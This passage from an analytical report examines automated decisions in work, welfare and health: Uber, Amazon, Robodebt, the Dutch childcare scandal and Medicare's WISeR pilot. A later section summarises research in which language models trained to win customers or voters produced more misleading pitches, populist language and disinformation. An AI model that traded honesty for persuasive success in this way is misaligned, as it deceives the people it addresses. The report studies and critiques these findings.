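The study also had no control group. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, so they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting. Dynamic pricing reached the rest of the country some months after London, and comparing cities during those months would have helped, but Uber has not published the dates. The study is good evidence that work got worse for most of these drivers. The new variation in Uber's share can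 be attributed to the software, which sets that share trip by trip, but it is unclear how much of the lost income the software caused.

### Pace and injuries at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses are the best-known case of software that sets the pace of physical work. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published an investigation of them. They calculated that the warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described internal Amazon studies, including Project Soteria, which linked injuries to the speed of work, and Project Elderwand, which linked back injuries to the number of items a worker picked. According to the Senate staff, Amazon declined to adopt changes that the studies had recommended.

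Amazon said the investigation was factually wrong and relied on old documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It also said that a later internal review had found Soteria's analysis flawed and that Amazon's injury rates had improved since 2019.

The comparison with the industry average is weaker evidence than the internal studies, because warehouses differ in what they handle and how carefully they record injuries. The internal studies compared people within one company, and that company had no motive to invent a problem. But they concern pace, and a human supervisor with a stopwatch can also make people work too fast. Finding out what tracking adds would require comparing injuries in similar warehouses with and without it, preferably with the same orders to fill.

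If the Senate staff are right, Amazon's managers knew of a probable harm and left it in place, as Facebook's managers did for a time with the "angry" emoji. But Facebook lost almost nothing by fixing its problem, whereas Amazon would lose either money or delivery speed if workers picked more slowly.

### Where the software helps

The same tools can make work safer or fairer. The AIM-WORK team write in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* that recent case studies often found fewer physical risks but more psychological ones. Cheon and Erickson mention research in which women gig workers felt safer because the platform tracked them. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which couriers for the delivery company Wolt found its software less harsh than Uber's, so companies can use the same basic technology more or less strictly.

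Uber could also use its data on where customers are to tell drivers when it isn't worth going out. One of the Uber drivers suggested this, and another agreed, complaining that "they invest a lot in AI, but they don't invest in our tools". Such advice would shorten the waits that caused most of the fall in pay, but Uber has little incentive to provide it as long as waiting costs the company nothing.

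People who expect prejudice from a human boss may prefer to be managed by a computer. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues cite some experiments in which people worked more productively under AI because they valued its consistency, and others in which AI management reduced motivation. They suspected that artificial set-ups explained some of the difference in results, so they designed a more realistic experiment.

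### The Iron Pickaxe Factory

In one experiment, 382 people who already played the video game Minecraft worked for a manager on a game server. Each had three rounds of ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe, while the manager's character watched. After each round the manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and these ratings paid nothing, 20 cents and 50 cents respectively. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to a human manager, a human manager with AI advice, or one of two AI managers. One AI applied rules about how quickly a worker progressed toward the pickaxe. The other was trained on ratings that crowdworkers gave to videos of the game.

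| Manager | Rated beginner | Rated advanced | Average pay per round | Motivation compared with human manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 46% | 29 cents | |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 31% | 26 cents | No detectable difference |
| AI using rules | 11% | 1% | 18 cents | No detectable difference |
| AI trained on videos | 47% | 1% | 11 cents | Lower |

The rule-based AI cut pay by about 40 percent, but its workers felt treated as fairly as those with a human manager. Workers who got a worse rating than they would have given themselves tended to call it unfair when the manager was human, but this tendency was much weaker under the rule-based AI.

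Dong and colleagues call this result "silent exploitation". In their view, workers' anger is one of the things that stop a human manager from underpaying them, and software that doesn't provoke anger removes that restraint. On that reading, this would be a clear example of amplification, since the same job paid less with AI than without it and the workers had less reason to object. An employer could read the result more favourably, as evidence that a consistent, impersonal rating need not demoralise anyone and that critics of algorithmic management have exaggerated how much people hate it.

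The right reading depends partly on whether workers deserved the lower ratings, and nobody had an independent measure of their skill. Based on their self-ratings, they could have expected about 28 cents a round, close to what human managers paid. Workers may have overrated themselves, but an AI that rates 1 percent of experienced players as advanced is probably too strict.

The workers may also have stayed calm because people mind being told that they are beginners but don't much mind missing the top grade, whoever rates them. The rule-based AI rarely rated anybody as advanced, but it also left fewer people with nothing than human managers did. The other AI rated almost half of its workers as beginners, and their motivation fell. The workers also couldn't talk to one another, as they would in a real workplace, so they had no way to find out that people with a human manager were earning more.

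Human managers who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation still paid 26 cents on average, close to what humans paid without it. This is more encouraging than the headline result because it suggests that managers with discretion can undo most of the pay cut, at least over 40 minutes in a game where they are spending someone else's money.

### Whether employers gain or are trapped

Many scholars of work regard algorithmic management as a transfer of power and income from workers to employers. On this view, these harms arise because employers wanted cheaper and more obedient labour and bought software that provides it, not because anyone failed to coordinate.

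A standard argument in labour economics explains how monitoring alone can do this. Suppose that slacking saves a worker effort that she values at £5, and that she loses her job if caught. She works hard only if

q × R ≥ 5

where q is the chance that her employer catches her, and R is how much more her job is worth to her than the next best one. If a supervisor catches one slacker in twenty, the employer has to make the job worth £100 more than the alternative. If software catches one in two, £10 is enough. She works exactly as hard as before, and £90 has moved from her to the employer. Workers with a union can refuse to give up the £90, and so can workers with plenty of other offers. Cheon and Erickson cite research that found algorithmic control especially effective over people who lack other job options.

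Competition can push employers into this transfer even when it leaves them worse off too. Suppose several delivery firms each earn 100, and strict pacing software adds g = 6 to the profit of any firm that adopts it. Each adoption also costs every firm h, because it pushes down delivery prices and leaves fewer people willing to do the job.

| Number of firms | h | Profit of each firm if all adopt | Result for employers |
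|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 101 | They gain |
| 5 | 2 | 96 | They lose |
| 10 | 1 | 96 | They lose |

In every row, a firm gains by adopting the software whatever the others do, and its workers have to move faster. In the first row, the firms keep part of what their workers lose, so they will oppose any law against strict pacing. In the other two rows, customers get the savings, so the firms would be better off if a law bound them all. Whether employers are trapped this way depends on how many rivals they have and how much of the gain those rivals force them to pass on to customers.

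The Uber study fits a transfer from workers to their employer better than it fits pressure from competition. Binns and colleagues report that passengers paid more, whereas rides should have become cheaper if competition had forced Uber to squeeze its drivers. The longer waits are a coordination failure among drivers, but they cost Uber nothing and help it pick up passengers quickly. The Minecraft experiment had no competing employers, so at most it supports the claim that AI makes such a transfer easier to carry out.

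Some warehouse operators probably adopt algorithmic management because competition forces them to, and others because it saves them money. Amazon is large enough to set the pace for its industry, so its smaller competitors probably aren't forcing its choices. Cheon and Erickson report that many other logistics firms proudly describe themselves as "Amazonifying" their operations. Some of these firms may have no choice if customers now expect next-day delivery, while others may like the savings. Profits after a whole industry has adopted the software could help distinguish the two motives. If margins rose, employers gained at their workers' expense. If margins stayed flat while prices fell, competition passed the gain to customers.

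The pattern across Europe is harder to attribute to one cause. Weak unions in Central and Eastern Europe would produce it, as the power explanation predicts, but so would fierce cost competition between firms there. The survey did not measure how many competitors each employer had.

### The Platform Work Directive

A law that binds every employer can help workers in either case, though employers who profit from a transfer will fight it harder. In 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive for the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps.

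According to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*, the EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that a person is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the directive also gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

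Member states had until the beginning of December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and most didn't. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries that had done so, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Two days later, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, counted four of 27. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft by late September.

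Employment status could affect the pressure on workers more than transparency does. A platform that has to pay people while they wait has a reason not to put too many of them on the road. But Uber drivers in Britain won recognition as workers in 2021, and Uber still doesn't pay them between trips, so the benefit depends on enforcement. Rights to information and review would help a courier whose account the software closed by mistake more than one whose pay is low because the software is working as the company intended.

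The directive also doesn't cover employees in warehouses, hospitals or call centres who have ordinary contracts but get their shifts and tasks from a computer. The Joint Research Centre brief suggests extending the debate to these workers. The German government has no plans to go beyond platform work.

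## What happens when welfare and health agencies automate decisions

People who claim benefits have only one welfare agency to deal with, whereas a warehouse worker who dislikes her employer's software can look for another job. The agency may have a target, such as saving a set sum or catching a set number of frauds, that conflicts with paying people what the law allows. Officials with discretion can ignore a bad target where it makes no sense, but if software takes over their decisions, the agency may pursue the target much further.

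The two best-documented failures of this kind, in Australia and the Netherlands, began before the current generation of AI, so they are evidence about automated institutions rather than about today's AI. Australia's scheme used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch tax office used an older statistical model to choose whom to check. In January 2026 the United States began testing AI reviews in Medicare, its health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, but researchers have measured only the first six months.

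### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls in any fortnight when they earn too much. The tax office usually knows only what they earned over the whole year. The welfare department had long compared the two records. Its staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips.

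In 2015 the government adopted a plan to save over A$1 billion by checking far more cases. Investigations were expensive, so the department stopped doing most of them. Instead, it told people whose records didn't match to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from five years earlier. If they didn't answer, software calculated a debt from the tax office's figure. This moved the burden of proof from the department to the people it was checking. By late 2016 the department was opening up to 20,000 cases a week, and Australians were calling the scheme Robodebt.

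The software used *income averaging*, which divides a year's pay equally among its 26 fortnights. Suppose a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job, earns nothing for the second half and correctly receives the full benefit.

| | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay | Benefit he received | Benefit according to the software |
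|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 | None claimed | |
| Last 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 |

The software calculates that he received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, when in fact he owes nothing. Averaging would have been accurate for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but people who go on and off benefits rarely have such steady pay.

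Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging income might not be lawful. Wilkie (2023), a member of parliament, recalls in *royal commission blows lid on robodebt* that he warned ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016, after distressed constituents contacted him. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in 2017 that it was charging people with debts they did not owe. Tribunal members also rejected averaging in many individual cases, but Robodebt continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government did not appeal those rulings, so it avoided a judgment that would have applied to everyone.

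In November 2019, the government conceded in a test case brought by Victoria Legal Aid that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The following year it settled a class action, cancelled all debts that relied on averaging and apologised. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

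The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its central finding, as summarised by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, was that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and the dishonesty and collusion that kept the legal problem hidden. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reports that the commission sharply criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two of the bodies that should have protected the public.

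The government had forecast that the scheme and its extensions would save about A$4.8 billion, but it spent about A$565 million more than it saved.

Robodebt is strong evidence that automation can amplify harm. Staff sometimes made the same averaging error before 2015, but much less often, and they could look for payslips first. After automation, the department no longer needed anyone like Taylor to agree before it raised a debt, so implicit alignment did little to restrain it. The software correctly did the calculation that officials had chosen, and ministers and senior officials kept it running after people told them the calculation was wrong.

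### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive an allowance for part of their childcare costs and pay the rest themselves. NL Times (2020) reports that from 2012 the tax office, which runs the allowance, treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. The office stopped their allowance without giving reasons and reclaimed what it had already paid.

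The tax office applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a mother received €10,000 in a year and should have paid €1,000 herself, but could prove only €900, the tax office reclaimed all €10,000. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed only a small part. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. Penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care.

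The tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. That article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number at over 1,600. We can't tell from either number how many of the children would have stayed at home if the tax office had not pursued their parents.

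From 2013 the tax office also used a statistical model that learned from past cases. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the model gave each application a risk score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, without learning the reasons for the scores. The model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020. Officials also discriminated without the model. They had treated dual nationality as suspicious in their own fraud investigations, and the tax office admitted that 11,000 people had faced extra checks.

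The model influenced which families the tax office suspected, while the all-or-nothing recovery rule determined how much they lost. If the office had chosen families by lottery instead, it could have checked just as many and ruined them just as thoroughly, although fewer of them would have been foreigners. Many of the same families would still have been checked unfairly if it had kept the model but used a proportionate recovery rule, but their bills would have been small.

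It is less clear that the law required the rule. The tax office said it did, and for years the country's highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the same law allowed officials to reclaim a proportionate amount. Officials had therefore had discretion all along, but they and the judges had interpreted the law as giving them none.

Parliament had passed the law and, after a much-publicised benefits fraud in 2013, demanded tougher action against cheats. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the first parliamentary inquiry found ministers, officials, parliament and judges had all played a part. The government resigned in January 2021. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, the first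 inquiry had established what happened but not how it could have happened, so a second inquiry took up that question. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people* (2024) reports that the second inquiry concluded in 2024 that the tax office had acted unlawfully, the courts had offered no protection, and the political climate had become so harsh that the hunt for fraud went largely unnoticed for years.

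In the Dutch case, people reviewed the files and signed the demands, and many of them made decisions as harsh as any software would have produced. The case is therefore much weaker evidence than Robodebt that removing discretion causes harm.

### How Medicare pays its AI reviewers

Doctors who treat patients under traditional Medicare have rarely needed permission in advance, which insurers call *prior authorisation*. Since 1 January 2026 they have needed it for more than a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, unless they treat first and risk Medicare refusing to pay. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers treatments that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies, one for each state, review the requests using AI and clinical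 staff.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, explains that Medicare pays its ordinary contractors the cost of each review, whatever they decide, but pays the WISeR companies a share of the money it doesn't spend.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, gives the formula. For each refusal that stands, the company receives

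payment = 0.25 × B × (1 − d) × q

where B is what Medicare typically spends on that treatment in the area, d is the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, and q is a quality score of 1, 0.95 or 0.9. The company earns nothing for an approval.

Suppose B is $1,000 and d is 5 percent. A company with the best quality score then earns $237.50 per lasting refusal, and one with the worst score earns $213.75, only 10 percent less. A company would therefore earn slightly more from 112 lasting refusals with the worst score than from 100 with the best.

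CMS included more substantial safeguards:

- A clinician has to review a request before the company refuses it as medically unjustified.
- The company should normally decide within three days, or two if waiting would endanger the patient.
- It must explain each refusal in detail, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like or discuss it with a specialist.
- Doctors who make at least ten requests and have 90 percent of them approved can earn an exemption.
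- The company loses its payment if a resubmission within 120 days or a later appeal succeeds.

Before the launch, the American College of Physicians objected in *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) that the formula rewards companies for cutting costs. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS answers that companies have reason to get each decision right the first time, because CMS monitors refusals and can reduce their pay or remove them.

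CMS is right that a refusal the doctor easily overturns earns the company nothing. But the company keeps its payment if the doctor or patient gives up, even if the patient needed the treatment. Suppose refusing a request takes $60 more of a clinician's time than approving it. At $237.50 per lasting refusal, a doubtful refusal is profitable if it has more than a 25 percent chance of standing. If AI drafts the explanation and reduces the extra cost to $20, a chance of just over 8 percent is enough. By making refusals cheaper, AI could therefore increase the harm from this payment formula even if it made no medical errors.

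The formula also uses refusals that are not overturned as a proxy for waste. The guide lets companies refuse requests over technical errors in the paperwork, and a company can be paid as much for such a refusal as for one that spares a patient useless surgery.

### The first results from WISeR

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes the best evidence so far on the pilot's effects, a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. In its first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap was widest in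 the first three months.

The pilot almost certainly caused much of this fall. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) notes that the six states had long had high rates of these treatments, so some decline might have happened anyway, but also reports that the use of other treatments there did not change significantly. The records include patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on pilot patients was probably larger. If they received half of all injections, for example, a 15 percent fall overall would mean a 30 percent fall for them.

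Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Levin-Scherz, a physician, considers all the targeted treatments low-value but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. The fall in treatment could therefore have mostly helped or mostly harmed patients. The payment formula also explains less of the fall than it might seem to, because a company earns nothing when a doctor stops requesting a treatment.

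The study does not isolate the effect of AI either, because it compares prior authorisation by AI companies with almost no prior authorisation. Human reviewers can refuse requests too. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers in three other American markets refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025. Medicare would have to use human reviewers in some states, under the same rules, to measure the effect of AI. It could also pay some companies per review to measure the effect of the payment formula.

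Reports of delay are easier to interpret. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. His clinic wanted him to make a third trip to fill in a form, but he didn't go.

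Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its patterns of refusals. Innovaccer's website for requests in Ohio was over a month late. Genzeon and Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults, and said they had fixed most or all of them.

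In April, 16 hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for treatments that patients used to receive in about two weeks. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, published that survey in a report on the pilot. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, finds widespread delays and refusals, as well as reports of patient harm, in about 1,000 pages of government records that her organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to get. The letters support the claim about delays, but Hanson notes that they do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Missing letters and late websites are also ordinary administrative failures that could have happened at a company without any AI.

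The pilot may not be the best way to save money. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* points out that skin substitutes, used on wounds, account for a large part of the spending on the targeted treatments, mainly because their prices have risen. In January 2026 Medicare standardised those prices across the country, which didn't require anyone to wait for treatment to be approved. CMS expects the change to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90 percent this year.

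### How long the errors lasted

| Error | How long it lasted | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | Over four years, until November 2019 | Claimants and their lawyers, through a case the government conceded |
| The Dutch all-or-nothing rule | Up to 15 years, until October 2019 | The court that had approved it, after journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal |
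| Missing and late WISeR decisions | CMS complained within six weeks; hospitals still reported delays in April | The companies, under pressure from CMS |
| Wrong WISeR refusals | Unknown | Nobody yet |

Medicare noticed its problems much sooner, but they were easier to notice. CMS can count letters that are 23 days late without medical knowledge, but somebody has to examine the patients before it can count wrong refusals. Similarly, nobody could tell which debts were false from the Robodebt department's own figures. An agency may therefore correct the errors it can easily measure and leave the more harmful ones uncorrected.

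Congress has had less influence. The GAO decided in May that the government should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The health department thought its announcement was exempt because it was only guidance. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes how the GAO's decision allowed a repeal vote. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up repeal. By then, CMS had postponed the pilot for two of the treatments, including deep brain stimulation, to allow more time to prepare.

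### What human officials get wrong

The case for keeping human discretion assumes that officials use it well. American disability examiners differ in how many claims they approve. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), by Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand, estimated that for 23 percent of applicants, the result depended on which examiner happened to receive the file. A later paper by the same researchers and David Autor found that longer waits for a decision, which slow examiners can cause, reduced applicants' employment and earnings for years.

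Judges seem to be no more consistent. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied how New York City judges decided whether to jail people before trial. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict this risk from a defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. They could not observe whether jailed defendants would have returned, so they estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. They checked the result by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar cases.

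In simulations based on past cases, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 25 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 42 percent fewer people with no more missed dates. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. But judges or defendants might have behaved differently if a court had used the model.

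Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a similar tool on child protection workers' real decisions about whether to investigate reports that a child may be in danger. In a randomised trial covering several thousand children, workers could see a computer's risk score for some children but not for others. Children whose scores the workers could see went to hospital with injuries roughly 30 percent less often.

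This is good evidence that automated predictions can improve public decisions, based on the kind of comparison that WISeR lacks. Workers could still overrule the tool's score. The tool also predicted something close to what the agency exists to prevent, whereas Robodebt's software produced debts for a government that wanted savings. A trial of the same tool with and without the workers' right to overrule it would show how much of the benefit depends on their discretion.

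## What happens when every competitor uses AI

Shops, candidates and job applicants have rivals, unlike a welfare agency. An AI tool that helps one of them win may be worth much less once the others have it too. If winning also requires more exaggeration, the exaggeration will remain after the advantage is gone. Researchers have tested whether training a language model to win makes it less honest. Others have studied what happens to employers and scientific archives when everyone who applies for a job or submits a paper can use AI.

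### Training language models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for customers, voters and readers. Anyone can download and retrain these models.

In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronic product from its Amazon description. In the second task, it wrote a campaign statement from a real candidate's biography, and in the third, it wrote a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

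During training, the model wrote competing versions of each message. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The characters read the versions, commented on them and picked the one they would buy, vote for or like.

The researchers used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they retrained the model on the version most characters picked and discarded the rest. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments, so it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

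The first three rows of the table show how often each trained model beat its own untrained version, where 50 percent is a tie. The other rows show how often a stronger model, GPT-4o, found a problem in the messages. All figures are percentages.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
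| Sales: contests won | | 50.08 | 50.52 | | 56.26 | 55.93 |
| Elections: contests won | | 52.41 | 53.04 | | 54.16 | 54.87 |
| Social media: contests won | | 55.44 | 57.51 | | 52.82 | 52.43 |
| Sales: misleading pitch | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
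| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encourages unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Training made the problem more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent under text feedback. That share fell in Llama's posts, even though Llama won more often after training, so a model can learn to win readers without making more things up. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often but won hardly any more contests. Neither Llama's posts nor Qwen's sales pitches fit the bargain in the paper's title, in which a competitor gives up honesty for success.

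The paper's abstract, the part most people will read, pairs some gains with the wrong harms. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning increased Llama's deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with harms from Qwen, which gained half as much. El and Zou kept these pairs in their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Correct pairs would sometimes look worse, since disinformation in Llama's campaign statements rose by 26.2 percent, more than the 22.3 percent in the abstract.

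The abstract also reports gains in percentage points but harms as relative increases. On social media, the 7.5 percent gain in engagement means that Qwen won 57.5 percent of contests instead of 50 percent. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation means that about three more posts in every hundred contained it.

"Disinformation" is a strong word here, because GPT-4o checked only whether a message contained any number that the source did not. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80. The check would flag that post but miss one that blamed the wrong group for the attack.

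GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 18 of 20 messages for four of the problems, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe acts. This check is too small for misleading pitches, which were very rare. The number of Qwen's pitches that GPT-4o flagged rose from about 9 to about 15 out of 1,024. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, that alone would produce about ten flags, and a check of ten honest pitches would probably not reveal the error.

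El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' gains were mostly larger than before, but the problems became more common in only 13 of 20 comparisons. The increase in populist language is the most reliable result, because it appeared with both models, both methods and both audiences. But the measure of populist language was whether GPT-4o detected phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a candidate can use sincerely.

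### From one winner to a whole market

Suppose two shops both use the untrained Llama. Each wins half of the customers, and 2.28 percent of their pitches are misleading. If one shop trains its model by rejection fine-tuning, it wins about 56 percent of the customers. If the other then does the same, each wins half again, but the share of misleading pitches rises to 2.41 percent. Both shops have paid for training without gaining customers, whereas the German petrol stations' margins rose when both competitors in a town adopted pricing software.

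That would be an incentive trap, though a mild one on these numbers. The experiment cannot show whether the shops would lose anything more, because each character had to buy one of the two products, so "sales" means a share of forced choices. Real customers who have learned to distrust online pitches can buy less from every shop, and that shared damage makes a trap severe. El and Zou measured something like g in the newspaper example, but not h.

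Real customers can also punish sellers for false claims. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Dorothy could not inspect the case, return it or write a bad review. El and Zou accept that real people could use outside knowledge to penalise invented claims, and they propose training on human feedback to test this. American law also prohibits deceptive sales claims. A seller of watch cases is probably more likely to be punished for a false claim than a candidate whose voters will never check his statistics.

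Some suppliers restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to retrain GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's system rejected the election task as unsafe. A campaign could still retrain a downloadable model, as the researchers did.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that rewarding a small model only for approval can make it more careless with facts, even when it is instructed to be truthful, but it is weak evidence about how much deception a real market would produce. The pattern may extend beyond persuasion. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

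### Effort as a filter

People who cannot check a message often judge the sender by the trouble she has taken. Economists call this *costly signalling*, an idea that Michael Spence applied to the job market in 1973. A signal separates good candidates from bad ones if

c₁ < B < c₂

where B is what a candidate gains by sending the signal, c₁ is what it costs a good candidate and c₂ is what it costs a bad one.

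Suppose a letter written for a specific job raises an applicant's expected earnings from applying by $10. Writing it takes a good programmer $4 worth of time, but would take a poor one $15 worth because he has trouble understanding the job. Only good programmers write such letters, so an employer can recognise them without testing anyone. If AI lowers both costs to 10 cents, everyone sends one and the employer learns nothing from the letters. The good programmer saves $3.90 but loses her way of standing out. She can't go back to a standard letter, because it would now make her look careless.

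Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal.

The researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they fit the job, such as whether the writer had clearly read the description and avoided stock phrases. Proposals copied almost word for word from the worker's other applications got no credit for fit. To estimate effort, the researchers measured the time between a worker's first click on the job and her application. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, that time averaged a minute and a half.

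Employers could learn something about workers even from so little effort. The best-tailored proposals won jobs nearly four times as often as the average proposal. The same worker wrote better-tailored proposals when she spent longer on them, and workers who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023 the website gave some paying members a button that wrote the proposal for them. By spring 2024, proposals written this way scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. They scored lower when the worker spent more time on them, so employers could no longer see effort in the text. Time spent still predicted a good result, but a high score no longer did.

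| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably looked at | 12 | 17 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a better-tailored proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a better reputation score | $28 | $46 |

"Better" here means one standard deviation higher. The later prices come from jobs posted after March 2024. Workers were sending more than twice as many applications for each job, and employers filled nearly the same share of jobs as before, so each application was less than half as likely to win. Some of the extra applications may not have come from AI, since the number of people applying also grew.

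### Who gained and who lost

The comparison over time cannot show whether employers hired worse workers, because AI was also changing what programmers could do and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a statistical model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would have happened if employers could learn nothing from written proposals.

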